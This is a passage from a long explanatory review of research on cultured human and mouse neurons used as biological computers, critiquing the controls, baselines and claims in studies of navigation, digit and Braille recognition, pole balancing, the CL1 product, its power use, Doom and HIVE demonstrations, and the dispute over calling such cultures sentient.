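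For the shuffled control, the team replayed the best recordings with the output regions assigned to the wrong moves. Agreement fell below a third, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance depended on the correct assignment. In fact the arithmetic guarantees this result. Three regions can be matched to three moves in six ways. Whichever region was most active and whichever move was right, exactly two of the six assignments give the right move. The average agreement over all six is therefore always one third. If the true assignment has agreement *a*, the other five must average:

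(6 × 1/3 − *a*) / 5 = (2 − *a*) / 5

With *a* = 0.5281, the exact value for the fifth episode, the formula gives 0.2944, which matches the published figure to four decimal places. The formula also accounts for the trend, since the shuffled agreement must fall by a fifth of any gain in the true agreement. This control would have come out just as well if the team had picked lucky recordings of cultures that moved at random.

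One of the five wrong assignments swaps left and right but leaves forward unchanged, and its agreement still rose from 0.33 to 0.41. Much of the gain therefore came from going forward at the right moments, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. Turning may have improved a little too, because the swap reduced agreement by 0.06 in the first episode and 0.12 in the last. The food positions repeated, so it is unclear whether these recordings reflect a general ability to follow the odour or improvement on one particular course.

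The best reply to the selection objection is replication. Zhou and colleagues applied the chosen settings to other cultures in other sessions and found that "learning was reproduced". This is the right test because the new recordings played no part in choosing the settings. However, they mention it only briefly among the study's limitations, without scores or the number of cultures, so readers can't tell how large the effect was without selection. The second round offers some indirect support, because settings chosen on mixed cultures with one chip layout also worked in cortical cultures with another.

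A stronger experiment would fix the 12 settings in advance, use fresh cultures and report every run. It could also assign the three moves to the three regions at random for each culture. Cultures that learn from feedback should adapt to whichever assignment they received, whereas drift would on average favour none. Like the Pong work, the study also lacks a yoked control, in which a living culture receives the same pulses as a playing culture, regardless of its own moves. Its baselines for the game scores were simulated random spikes and replayed spontaneous activity.

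### What it means to beat a deep Q-network

Zhou and colleagues compared the best cultures with a deep Q-network (DQN) that had the same number of steps. When the cultures played without a break, they scored 1.18 times as high as the DQN and 3.6 times as high as replayed spontaneous activity. When they rested between episodes, they scored 1.25 and 5.6 times as high. The team tried about 9,500 configurations of the DQN and compared the same top percentage of settings on each side, which is fairer than comparing tuned cultures with untuned software. But taking the best few per cent favours whichever side varies more from run to run.

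The DQN was tiny, with a single hidden layer of eight units, and it learned from each step only once. DQNs usually store their experiences and train on them repeatedly to learn more from a small number of steps. The team did not allow this, so that the software would learn under the same conditions as the cells.

Turning left at −1, going forward at 0 and turning right at +1 solves most of the task. A program could keep a table with nine entries, one for each pairing of a reading with a move, and record which pairings earned points. In 150 steps it could try each pairing about 16 times. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out methods like this because they wanted to compare the cultures with another network that learns. That is reasonable for studying how networks learn, but it makes the DQN's score in 150 steps a poor measure of how quickly software can master the task.

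With up to 1,000 episodes of training, 200 times the original number, the DQN levelled off at about 0.75 of the maximum possible score. It needed at least 20 episodes, or 600 steps, to match what the cultures achieved in five. A computer can run 600 steps of a game this simple almost instantly, while the cultures took at least 15 minutes to complete their 150. In the earlier Pong comparison, the cultures were likewise ahead of three programs after 70 rallies and behind them after tens of thousands. In both cases the cultures may have needed fewer attempts than these particular programs, which would be useful only where attempts are limited and speed matters little. Zhou and colleagues note that the cultures' scores had not levelled off after five episodes, so their highest achievable score is unknown.

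### Two digits, then four

The Dresden group's digit study of July 2026 tested the CL1 outside the company, but used only one culture. Schottlender and colleagues sent the culture shrunken images of a handwritten 0 or 1 and compared several ways of encoding the brightness of each square in the image. Each session had 1,000 images and lasted about three hours, followed by three hours' rest. The table gives the best session for each method, with accuracy before and after the researchers froze the decoder and switched on the feedback.

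| Brightness encoded as | Decoder uses | Sessions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacing of pulses in a burst | Earliest spike | 55 | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Pulse rate | Spike counts | 3 | 85.9% | 62.1% |
| Pulse rate | Earliest spike | 7 | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| Timing within a repeating cycle | Spike counts | 2 | 72.7% | 52.5% |
| Delay before the first pulse | Earliest spike | 1 | 67.8% | 51.0% |

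Guessing would give 50 per cent. The table exaggerates the lead of bursts, because the best of 55 sessions will usually beat the best of one or two even if the methods are equally good. But the number of attempts can't fully explain that lead. The 95.6 per cent came from a group of only four burst sessions, in which the team carefully chose moderately active electrodes for the images and used just four electrodes for each kind of feedback. The best of another 39 burst sessions, which used electrodes whose activity was drifting, reached 83.3 per cent.

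At most 3.7 percentage points of the final accuracy could come from learning by the culture, because the decoder already distinguished the two digits with 91.9 per cent accuracy before any feedback. Under the other four methods, accuracy fell once feedback began. The feedback may have disrupted the responses, or the responses may have drifted away from those the frozen decoder was trained on. Schottlender and colleagues do not report any sessions with a frozen decoder and no feedback, which could distinguish between these explanations.

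The study also provides little support for the idea that cultures learn by avoiding unpredictable pulses. The "unpredictable" feedback was a steady 5 Hz train of pulses lasting four seconds, which is easy to predict. Schottlender and colleagues chose it because that rate is low compared with the cells' usual activity.

When the researchers used four digits instead of two, accuracy with feedback dropped to 50.6 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. They suggest the culture may be unable to represent enough different patterns under this set-up. In later sessions, activity became concentrated in one part of the chip, and accuracy fell despite their attempts to correct for this. They present the results as evidence about one culture and plan to repeat the work on others.

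Zero and one are also unusually easy to tell apart. A 0 normally has a gap in the middle, where a 1 has its stroke, and ordinary software can separate them almost perfectly. Without running the same decoder directly on the 16 brightness values, one can't tell whether passing the images through living cells helped, made no difference or lost information.

### Braille letters and the signal that goes in

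A group at the University of Bristol made this comparison for touch in *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids* (Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier, 2025). They used human brain organoids about half a millimetre wide on FinalSpark's remote platform. A robot arm slid a soft touch sensor across each of the 26 Braille letters ten times at each of five depths, which gave 1,300 recordings.

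Software divided the sensor's surface into eight areas and assigned each area to one of the eight electrodes under an organoid. For each area it turned four features of the touch into four features of the stimulation:

- Stronger contact meant more pulses, from 4 to 10.
- Longer contact meant wider pulses, from 50 to 300 microseconds.
- A later peak in contact meant a later start, by up to 4 milliseconds.
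- More variable contact meant a larger current, from 4 to 20 microamps.

After each burst of stimulation, the software counted spikes at each of the eight electrodes for half a second. A support vector machine, a standard program that learns to sort examples into categories, then used the counts to predict the letter. It was right 61 per cent of the time on average with one organoid, and 83 per cent with the combined counts from three. Guessing would be right just under 4 per cent of the time.

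Liu and colleagues then gave the same kind of program the pulse settings directly, without the organoids, and it identified 82 per cent of the letters. An organoid cannot add information about a letter that the pulses did not contain. Here a single organoid lost much of the information in the pulses, at least as far as eight spike counts can show, and three organoids together preserved about as much as the program could use.

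The group argues that the organoids still contributed, because the three-organoid system was more accurate with damaged data. When the researchers added one type of random noise to half of the channels, accuracy stayed at 83 per cent with the organoids and fell to 55 per cent without them. With occasional extreme values, the figures were 68 and 65 per cent. But the researchers added the noise to the spike counts after the organoids had responded. The test therefore shows that noise affects three sets of readings less than one, not that living tissue can clean up a noisy touch signal. Testing that would require corrupting the touch data before using it to stimulate the organoids.

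The journal's announcement, *Mini brain organoids ‘reading’ Braille marks key step towards biohybrid computing* (2026), adds that scientists aren't sure why three organoids did so much better than one. Liu and colleagues suspect that each organoid transforms the same pulses slightly differently, so their errors partly cancel. They could test part of this by stimulating one organoid three times and combining its responses. If accuracy rose as much as it did with three organoids, repetition alone could explain the gain.

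Liu and colleagues describe their work as a study of encoding and decoding, not a direct test of learning. The organoids received no feedback and had no opportunity to learn to read. New Atlas nevertheless reported the work in October 2026 under the headline *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026).

### Mouse organoids that balance a pole

In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, published in *Cell Reports* in 2026, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues at the University of California, Santa Cruz, set out to train organoids grown from mouse stem cells. The organoids had to keep a virtual pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right, a standard problem in control engineering. An attempt ended when the pole leaned more than 16 degrees.

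The team first recorded each organoid's spontaneous activity to locate individual neurons, then stimulated them one by one to see which others responded. They used this map to choose two neurons (or small groups that the electrodes could not separate) to receive the pole's angle and two to control the cart. If the organoid never kept the pole up for ten seconds in the first 15 minutes, the team chose again. Organoids tended to do better later if stimulating one chosen neuron reliably made another fire. The strength of these direct links accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in the best performances.

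Training pulses went to other neurons, and only between attempts. After each attempt, if the average balancing time over the last five attempts was lower than the average over the last 20, the software delivered a burst of stimulation lasting about a third of a second. The team compared three conditions: no bursts, bursts to five randomly chosen neurons, and "adaptive" bursts to a pair of neurons chosen by a reinforcement learning program. The program kept a running estimate of how much performance had improved after stimulation of each pair, and favoured the pairs with the highest estimates.

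Each 15-minute cycle of attempts counted as a success if the organoid's better attempts lasted longer than 20.5 seconds. The team set this threshold at the cutoff for the top 1 per cent of results from the best random controller they simulated. These success rates come from the December 2024 full text.

| Training | Cycles | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| No bursts | 131 | 2.3% |
| Random bursts | 68 | 4.4% |
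| Adaptive bursts, alternating with the other conditions | 92 | 22.8% |
| Adaptive bursts in every cycle | 141 | 45.4% |

UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Brain organoids can be trained to solve a goal-directed task* (2026), compares a 46 per cent success rate for adaptive training with 4.5 per cent for random training. But the 46 per cent comes from organoids that received adaptive training in every cycle, while the random training alternated with other conditions. In the alternating experiments, the success rates were 22.8 per cent for adaptive training and 4.4 per cent for random training, about a fivefold difference instead of tenfold. That is still a substantial effect, and the control is better than any in the navigation study because the organoids in every condition were alive and playing the same game.

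The experiment still has two weaknesses. Many cycles came from the same organoid, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of cycles, as in the Pong experiment. Also, the random bursts went to five neurons while the adaptive ones went to two, so the conditions differed in the pattern of stimulation as well as in how the software chose it. Random bursts to pairs of neurons would have been a closer match.

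The experiment also differs from Cortical Labs' work in where learning from consequences takes place. In the Pong and navigation experiments, the feedback followed a fixed rule, and any link between a move and its result had to form in the cells. At Santa Cruz, the program learned which bursts tended to help and kept using them. The tissue must have changed, since the rules for reading the angle and moving the cart stayed the same, but it could have changed without connecting its own activity with success or failure. In the university's announcement, Ash Robbins describes the program as an "artificial coach" and says that the team can shift an organoid from one state to a target state.

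Keith Hengen, a biologist at Washington University in St. Louis who was not involved, concludes in the same announcement that the capacity for adaptive computation is "intrinsic to cortical tissue itself". The results are good evidence that the tissue can adapt, but weaker evidence that it can find a solution without a program searching for one. The random condition is more relevant to that second question, since its bursts depended on performance but the program did not select them. Robbins and colleagues found that the random condition beat no training (p = 0.031), and argue that organoids can learn something from generic feedback. However, the difference was small, and only three cycles in each of these two conditions reached the success threshold.

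The same paper gives a reason for caution about simple learning tasks in general, citing an experiment in which an electrically active hydrogel, a water-filled polymer containing no cells, appeared to learn Pong. Improvement at a game is therefore not enough to show that neurons have learned as an animal does. Showing that also requires controls that identify what changed and why.

### How long the changes last

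Learning in animals depends largely on lasting changes in the connections between neurons, and organoids have some of the machinery for this. Alam El Din, Moenkemoeller and colleagues (2025) at Johns Hopkins University looked for this machinery directly, instead of giving the organoids a game to play, in *Human neural organoid microphysiological systems show the building blocks*. They measured genes that neurons switch on soon after strong activity and that biologists associate with memory. They also tested whether stimulation altered particular connections for short and long periods. They found that the organoids formed connections, carried receptors for the brain's main excitatory and inhibitory chemicals, and had these genes switched on. Learning requires these features, but an organoid could have them all without ever having learned a task.

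*Long-Term Potentiation and Closed-Loop Learning in Paired Brain Organoids*, by Rountree, Schmidt and colleagues, describes pairs of human organoids linked by nerve fibres. After training with stimulation, the connections responded more strongly than those in untrained pairs, and a growth factor that supports neurons increased the effect. The researchers want to use the system to test drugs. The Johns Hopkins group wants to test chemical safety in a similar way, which Mohapatra, Alam El Din and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Towards learning and memory risk assessment with human brain organoids*.

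Improvements at tasks have been much shorter-lived. In Pong, they did not reliably carry over between sessions. At Santa Cruz, organoids trained for 15 minutes had returned to their starting level after 45 minutes of rest. David Haussler, one of the project's leaders, thinks longer-lasting learning will probably require more sophisticated organoids, perhaps with several brain regions.

In the navigation study, agreement in the best recordings fell from 0.39 to 0.33 across the first two-minute rest, but rose across each later one. Trials were also two minutes apart, so a culture starting a new trial had usually played the same game shortly before. Even in the best 10 per cent of recordings, agreement in the first episode was only 0.35, though a culture that remembered how to steer should have started well above chance. The pulse settings changed between trials, so perhaps what the cells had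 learned did not transfer to the new pulses. Zhou and colleagues avoid the word "memory" and say they can't rule out carry-over from earlier trials.

Stimulation can affect tissue for days, but not necessarily in useful ways. In *Stimulus-Evoked Network Dynamics in Human Cortical Organoids*, Nadimi, Gogineni and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark stimulated two organoids on five days over a week and left a third organoid of the same age unstimulated until the last day. On that day, the third organoid responded across about 93 per cent of the electrodes, and the repeatedly stimulated ones across about 10 per cent. In the repeatedly stimulated organoids, the first response of a session stayed fairly strong, but later ones faded quickly. The finding is preliminary because the study used only three organoids, and its current of 100 microamps was 40 times the strongest used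 in the navigation study. Still, anyone who trains the same tissue day after day should compare it with unstimulated tissue of the same age, because a decline caused by the pulses could hide any learning.

### Who has repeated what

Experiments at Cortical Labs and Santa Cruz now both support the general finding that feedback can improve how neurons in a dish perform a simple task. They used different tissue, equipment, tasks and feedback, so their agreement strengthens the evidence somewhat. The Santa Cruz result doesn't confirm Cortical Labs' particular claims about how cultures learn, because a program chose the most effective bursts. The Dresden and Bristol groups confirmed that outside researchers can send signals through living human neurons and decode the responses, but neither group repeated the Pong or navigation experiment.

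The field is also small, and its groups overlap. The Johns Hopkins paper lists three authors affiliated with Cortical Labs, including Brett Kagan. Two members of the Santa Cruz team worked with Cortical Labs staff to write a 2025 guide to setting up this kind of laboratory, although the pole-balancing study lists no author from the company.

Outsiders can at least reanalyse the Santa Cruz results. Robbins (2025) released the processed data from 19 organoids and 432 training cycles, along with the software for running the experiments. When Zhou and colleagues published the navigation study, they said their data and code would follow soon. With the complete recordings, other researchers could average the agreement over every run and see how much of the rise from 0.39 to 0.53 remains without selection.

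## Commercial systems in use: what has been sold, shown and measured

Cortical Labs sells its machine and rents out access to others that it runs in Melbourne, so researchers who doubt its results can test the neurons themselves. Since 2025, this business has added prices, installations, power readings and public demonstrations to the evidence from experiments. Most of this newer evidence comes from the company and its partners.

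### The CL1 as a product

The CL1 went on sale in 2025 for $35,000. Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market*, quoting IEEE Spectrum, gave a price of $20,000 per unit in a rack of 30 and said a first batch of 115 units would begin shipping that summer. The batch size does not show how many customers the company had. Remote access costs $300 a week per unit, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*, so the purchase price would cover about 117 weeks of rental. A buyer who kept a unit running that long would need at least five cultures, since the cells live for six months at most.

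Cortical Labs calls the CL1 the world's first code-deployable biological computer. Schottlender and colleagues point out in their survey that an earlier commercial platform, NeuroRighter, already let laboratories run cultures in a closed loop, but they describe the CL1 as the first standardised system that can be scaled up. Kagan explained in Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available* that the CL1's life support consists of waste filters, temperature control, gas mixing and pumps. The company says it grows neurons on its own custom chips, but Zhou and colleagues used 60-electrode arrays from another supplier, Multi Channel Systems, in the navigation study.

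According to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*, the CL1 has 59 inputs and an output delay of under a millisecond, compared with eight inputs and a five-millisecond delay in the Pong system. Short delays are useful because a connection between two neurons can strengthen or weaken depending on which one fires milliseconds before the other. In a July conference talk, Kagan, Hogan and colleagues (2026) argued that cultures can reliably process information only if the timing and structure of their input are consistent.

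Users write Python programs to control the stimulation and read the spikes. According to Cortical Labs, applications run on the unit itself, which has a touchscreen and can connect to cameras, motors and other USB devices. Cortical Labs' *Cortical Cloud* describes a remote service that works through a browser. Users write code in Jupyter notebooks, a common tool in data science, and send it to one or more units while staff in Melbourne look after the cells. They can also test a program without a live culture by using a simulator, which supplied the baselines for the navigation study.

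National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* reported that customers of FinalSpark's rival service can expose the tissue to dopamine and serotonin. This lets them try chemical feedback as well as electrical, an option that the published CL1 experiments have not used.

Cortical Labs advertises its cloud for uses "from customer service to security protocols", which are far more demanding than finding food in a six-by-six grid. The CL1 makes more sense as a laboratory instrument, because studying neurons only requires them to behave like neurons, while a computer has to give correct answers consistently over time. The company also promotes the CL1 as an alternative to animal testing. One researcher, Dr Acosta, told ChannelLife that with the machine, researchers don't have to move cells out of an incubator to take readings. Friston, whose theory inspired the feedback in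 the Pong experiment, said that the technology's real gift "is not to computer science" but to scientists who want to experiment on "a little synthetic brain".

### Melbourne and Singapore

On 10 March 2026 Cortical Labs announced a biological data centre in Melbourne and plans for another in Singapore. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) said that both were small and that the technology was years or decades from challenging mainstream computing. Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026), a secondary source, reports that the Melbourne site has 120 units. Zhou and colleagues took power readings from 67 units over two days, so the company had dozens in operation.

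The Singapore project has three partners. Cortical Labs supplies the machines, and DayOne, a Singapore-based data-centre developer, provides capital and strategic input. The medical school of the National University of Singapore hosts the rack and grows the cells. NUS Medicine (2026) announced on 11 March that Rickie Patani, a professor of neuroscience, would supervise that work.

On 6 August the partners showed the prototype to more than 80 guests. The event included a live demonstration of the units and their neural activity, according to NUS Medicine (2026). The public announcement of the 20-unit rack followed on 17 August, according to Entrepreneur's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore*. The university calls it the world's first independently operated rack of its kind. The demonstration showed that the equipment worked and the cells were firing, but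 did not test what the rack could compute.

The next step is to put biological computers in one of DayOne's commercial data centres. Hon Weng Chong, the chief executive of Cortical Labs, said the prototype "shifts the conversation from research to commercial application". That shift will be demanding because data centre customers expect the same program to give the same result every month, and these machines need new cells at least twice a year.

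### How many neurons a unit holds

Published neuron counts for the CL1 differ by a factor of four. IEEE Spectrum gave 800,000 neurons per unit at launch, and Schottlender and colleagues gave about the same number for the cultures available through the cloud. The company said "around 200,000" in its 2026 Doom video, according to Tom's Hardware's *200,000 living human neurons on a microchip demonstrated playing Doom*. The Singapore rack would hold 16 million neurons by the higher count and 4 million by the lower.

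The lower figure has better support, at least for the navigation study. Zhou and colleagues seeded each mixed culture in that study with 200,000 neurons. For the later cultures they left out the hippocampal half of the mixture, so they may have used as few as 100,000. Some cells die between seeding and testing, so the number of living neurons was probably lower. Cortical Labs may also have used different recipes for different customers or at different times, so both published figures could be right.

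The total cell count for a rack can also mislead, because neurons in separate units are not physically connected. The Singapore rack contains 20 small networks, not one network of 4 or 16 million cells.

### Doom

In February 2026 Cortical Labs posted a video of neurons on a CL1 playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player moves through corridors and shoots enemies. The project came out of a hackathon the company held with Stanford University. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, paired the neurons with a standard learning algorithm, as Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reported.

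Doom is a very different case from Pong because the software around the cells was also learning, whereas Pong used fixed rules to turn spikes into moves. In *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Buntz (2026) examined the project's code and found an acknowledgement that the decoder could become a "policy head", the part of a learning program that chooses the actions. Such a decoder could learn to play using whatever information reached it, even if the cells only passed signals along and never changed.

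The hybrid system did better than the algorithm alone, which Scientific American took as a sign that the cells were contributing. If the result holds in repeated runs, the cells probably contributed something, but the comparison does not show what. A culture returns many noisy signals that depend on earlier input as well as the latest, and a decoder may learn more easily from these than from the raw input. Reservoir computing uses this effect, which does not require the cells to learn. Noise alone can also help a learning program by making it try moves it would otherwise ignore.

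Cole's code includes ablation modes, which disable or replace part of a system to show how much that part matters. A good test of the cells' contribution would train identical decoders on live spikes, spikes recorded in another session, and random spikes. Freezing the decoder and checking whether play keeps improving would then test whether the cells learn. A video isn't enough to settle either question, but anyone with access to a CL1 could run these tests because the code is public.

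### The robot dog

In October 2026 McRae reported that cultured neurons could guide a robot dog. The same article covered the navigation project by Cortical Labs and Honda, but the agent in the navigation study was entirely simulated, and Zhou and colleagues mention robot control only as a long-term possibility. The study's controls therefore provide no evidence about a physical robot.

Robot dogs normally have their own software for balancing and moving their legs. If the neurons only chose between going forward, turning left and turning right, they would be doing the same job as in the grid, and the robot's software would do the rest. They would also be slow, since a move and its feedback took 6 to 12 seconds in the best settings of the navigation study, or five to ten moves a minute. To measure the neurons' contribution, researchers could compare how often the same robot reaches its target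 when it follows the neurons' live commands, random commands, and commands recorded from a culture that was steering a different course.

### HIVE

Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a system of 15 linked CL1 units, at the first International Conference on Organoid Intelligence, held in Washington on 26 and 27 October 2026. The company linked the units because a culture that performs well one day may do worse the next, and Kagan said that useful systems can't depend on one culture working perfectly every time, according to WATTBA's *Vijftien computers met menselijke hersencellen werken samen en presteren beter dan één* (2026). Other units can compensate for one that performs poorly or stops responding.

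The company tested HIVE on guiding a character through a grid and on recognising symbols.

| Test | System | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, share of maximum score | DQN | about 32% |
| Grid, share of maximum score | Best single CL1 | 40% |
| Grid, share of maximum score | Several units choosing each move together | about 70% |
| Grid, share of maximum score | Groups of units handling separate parts of the task | about 80% |
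| Symbols, accuracy | Before linking | about 80% |
| Symbols, accuracy | Seven linked units | 99% |

These are the company's own preliminary figures, as both WATTBA and *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) make clear. The amount of press coverage adds little to the evidence because some reports draw on others. For example, *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena* (Andrés, 2026) drew on the New Atlas report *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026).

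Simple voting could account for most of the improvement in symbol recognition. Suppose that seven units are each right 80 per cent of the time, make their mistakes independently and never exchange a signal. The probability that at least four of them are right is:

P = Σ C(7, k) × 0.8ᵏ × 0.2⁷⁻ᵏ, for k = 4 to 7

Here k is the number of units that are right, and C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of seven. The four terms, 0.115, 0.275, 0.367 and 0.210, add up to 0.967, so a program that took the majority answer would be right about 97 per cent of the time. With more than two symbols it could do better, because wrong votes would be divided among several answers. With ten symbols and evenly scattered mistakes, the most common answer would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Real units would gain less if they tended to fail on the same difficult symbols. Even so, a rise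 from 80 to 99 per cent is not good evidence that the cultures cooperated.

Cortical Labs makes a stronger claim, that the linked units seemed to divide up tasks without being taught to. But the highest score in the grid came when the researchers divided the task between groups of units, so it doesn't show that the cells learned to do this on their own. Even if some units were better at one part of a task, they might have been that way from the start, since every culture wires itself differently. To show that linking made the units specialise, the researchers would have to record what each one does before and after they are linked. They could also stop the units from exchanging signals while still combining their answers by vote. If the scores stayed the same, the vote would explain the improvement.

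The comparison with the DQN is also flawed. The best single unit scored 40 per cent to the DQN's 32, a ratio of 1.25, which Zhou and colleagues also reported for cultures that rested between episodes. The company may have reused that study's results as its baselines. If so, the 32 per cent came from a tiny program with very little training. It would be fairer to compare a group of cultures with a group of separately trained programs that also voted on each move.

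### Power readings and the energy claim

Cortical Labs says its neural systems need "minimal energy and training data to master complex tasks". Live Science, citing the company's website, reported that the CL1 uses a few watts. Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 22.7 watts, several times higher. They collected 96,186 readings from 67 units over two days, about one per unit every two minutes, and 98 per cent of the readings were between 10.6 and 25.5 watts.

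The Next Web's *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* gives a more recent company figure of about 25 watts per unit, which agrees with these measurements. At the launch, ChannelLife reported 850 to 1,000 watts for a rack of 30 units. That works out to a higher 28 to 33 watts per unit, possibly because the rack contains shared equipment that also draws power. At the median, the 20 units in Singapore would use 454 watts in total.

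Hardly any of this power goes to the neurons. Zhou and colleagues cite an estimate of 10 to 20 watts for the whole human brain. Divided among 86 billion neurons, that is at most about a quarter of a billionth of a watt each. If cultured neurons use energy at a similar rate, 800,000 of them need less than a fifth of a milliwatt, under a hundred-thousandth of what the CL1 draws. The electronics and life support use the rest. Neurons could therefore be efficient even if a computer containing them is not.

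The navigation study provides enough information to estimate the energy used per move. In the best settings, 2 to 4 seconds of input and twice as much feedback add up to 6 to 12 seconds. Multiplying by the median power gives:

- 22.7 watts × 6 seconds ≈ 136 joules
- 22.7 watts × 12 seconds ≈ 272 joules

A run of 150 moves therefore takes between 20,000 and 41,000 joules, or about 6 to 11 watt-hours.

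Zhou and colleagues mention that a workstation with a graphics processor typically draws 579 to 641 watts. That is about 25 times as much power as the CL1 draws, but the energy needed for a job also depends on how long it takes. A workstation drawing 641 watts uses 136 joules in about a fifth of a second. The DQN in the study was so small that it could choose a move with a few dozen multiplications. Learning takes more arithmetic, but a modern computer could still do it in a tiny fraction of that time, so it almost certainly uses far less energy than the CL1 on this task.

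The grid is a poor test of the general claim of an energy advantage, so the result doesn't refute it. Most of the CL1's power goes to overhead that would hardly change if the culture did a harder task. The experimenters chose the length of each step and its feedback, and nobody knows how much faster the cells could work. A larger system might also share one set of pumps and heaters among many cultures. The comparison might come out differently if a culture could do something that takes conventional computers a great deal of energy. So far, though, researchers have tested cultures on tasks that ordinary software does with little energy, so no measurement supports the claim either.

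Zhou and colleagues argue that the usual measure, arithmetic operations per second per watt, does not work for neurons, because they do not do arithmetic in discrete steps and nobody fully understands how they process information. A quick calculation supports this. The same source that gives the brain's power estimates its capacity at about a billion billion operations per second. If capacity scaled with the number of neurons, a culture of 800,000 would perform 9 trillion operations per second. Yet the cultures in the navigation study took seconds to choose one of three moves, and often chose wrongly.

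The figure of 136 to 272 joules also leaves out some of the energy used, such as that needed to keep a culture warm and fed for two months before it can play, and to run the separate server that managed the search for better settings. Keeping a unit's cells alive when no one is using it takes 0.54 kilowatt-hours a day at the median power, or about 100 kilowatt-hours over six months. A useful benchmark would set a task and a required score, then count all the energy each system needs to reach that score, including the energy for growing the cells or training the software.

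### Demonstrations compared with controlled experiments

Some practical questions are easier to answer by using the machines than by running a controlled experiment, because one working example can be enough to show that something is possible. The installations show that dozens of units can run over the same period and that a university in another country can host a rack. Cole's project shows that an outsider can connect a culture to a complicated game. Commercial use could also reveal how often cultures die early and how much their performance varies from week to week, which a study that concentrates on the best 1 per cent of recordings can't do. Customers would learn this only if operators published their failures too.

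A demonstration can't show why a system performed well. In Doom, the trained software might have played well even if the cells learned nothing, and in HIVE, a vote could have raised the scores even if the cultures never influenced each other. To test these explanations, researchers have to change one part of the system and leave the rest alone. In the 2022 Pong experiment, for example, they removed the feedback while still giving the cells the ball's position. But Pong is a very simple game, and the experiment can't show whether such systems are useful or affordable.

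An experiment on the Singapore rack could combine both kinds of evidence, since the rack has 20 units and the university team grows its own cells rather than getting them from Cortical Labs. Ten cultures could play the navigation game while the other ten served as yoked controls, which the Pong and navigation studies lacked.

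## What theories of consciousness imply for neurons on a chip

Even a perfect yoked control would show only whether a culture learns from consequences, not whether it feels anything. To judge whether it feels, researchers need a theory of what consciousness requires. They also need to agree on what their terms mean, which is where the argument over the Pong experiment began.

### The dispute over "sentience"

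In March 2023, five months after publishing the Pong experiment, *Neuron* printed a protest from 30 researchers. *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023) objected to the Pong paper's claim that a layer of neurons could "display intelligent and sentient behavior". It said that many scientists had reacted badly to the article, and rightly. The neuroscientists Ilya Monosov and Emmanuel Procyk wrote the letter, and the other 28 signed it and commented on the text, so the long list of names is evidence of widespread irritation but not of 30 separate reviews of the data.

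Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in the same issue with *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, answering complaints that they had oversold the work, used unsupported terms, left out earlier research and risked confusing the ethical debate. They admitted the missing citations, blaming lack of space, but defended the terms. They had meant "sentience" to be "deflationary", in line with the literature on the free energy principle, where "surprise" and "belief" also have technical meanings. Their definition, "responsive to sensory impressions", came from a 2020 article by Friston, Wiese and Hobson, who had said they did not mean subjective experience.

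The reply shows that the Pong paper, read with its definition, does not claim that the neurons feel anything. But if sentience is just adaptive response to input, then "learn and exhibit sentience" means hardly more than "learn". Kagan and colleagues say they added a clear definition after receiving comments on the preprint, so they could have changed the title then, but they kept it. The word "sentience" may lead readers to think that something in the dish can suffer, which is a more serious mistake than the muddled idea of the theory they would get from misunderstanding "surprise".

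Other parts of the reply are weaker. Kagan and colleagues report that less than 9 per cent of the response to their work was negative, but people can be enthusiastic about a result they have misunderstood. They defend "intelligent" by noting that researchers have catalogued at least 71 definitions of intelligence, many of which fit their usage, but most adaptive systems would fit a few of that many definitions.

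They also say that Pereira, Garcia and Muotri found their definition useful in *Neural Stimulation of Brain Organoids with Dynamic Patterns* (2023). But Pereira and colleagues define sentience as the capacity to perceive stimuli and form a feeling that guides the response. This requires more than responsiveness, although they distinguish it from consciously experiencing the feeling. They propose to "educate" organoids with signals recorded in the Amazon rainforest until the organoids become sentient, which would be unnecessary if responding to input were enough.

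Cortical Labs' publicity is hard to reconcile with a deflationary intention. *Playing Brains* (Milford, Shaw and Starke, 2023) quotes a 2021 essay in which the company called its creation "an entirely new mode of being". Balci and colleagues were right that the experiment was described in misleading terms and gave no evidence of feeling. Their objection to the terms does not affect the finding that feedback improved play.

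Kagan and colleagues proposed that papers include glossaries and that the field work towards a standard vocabulary, but agreement has been slow. In *Assessing the Utility of Organoid Intelligence*, Nestor and Wilson (2025) argue that researchers should drop the term "organoid intelligence" because it encourages hype and premature regulation. They first treat sentience as "meaningful responses to stimuli", which is close to Kagan's usage. Later they call it a category mistake to equate organised electrical activity with sentience, because such activity does not by itself indicate subjective experience. That argument depends on sentience meaning subjective experience, so the paper uses the word in two senses even though it is about careful terminology.

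*Human Brain Organoid Research and Applications*, an article on legal questions, more usefully distinguishes sentience from experience that is neither good nor bad. Most theories of consciousness are about experience of any kind, so one could imply that a culture was conscious but leave open whether the culture was sentient.

### Applying theories to tissue that cannot report

Croxford and Bayne (2024), in *The Case Against Organoid Consciousness*, cite a review that lists 22 neurobiological theories of consciousness, none of which has general support. Scientists test such theories mainly by comparing brain activity with what people report experiencing, but a culture of neurons reports nothing. The problem is circular, because researchers need a theory to decide which things are conscious but can't test the theory without knowing which things are conscious. Croxford and Bayne think researchers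 can work through this problem gradually, by revising their theories and their judgments about which things are conscious in light of each other.

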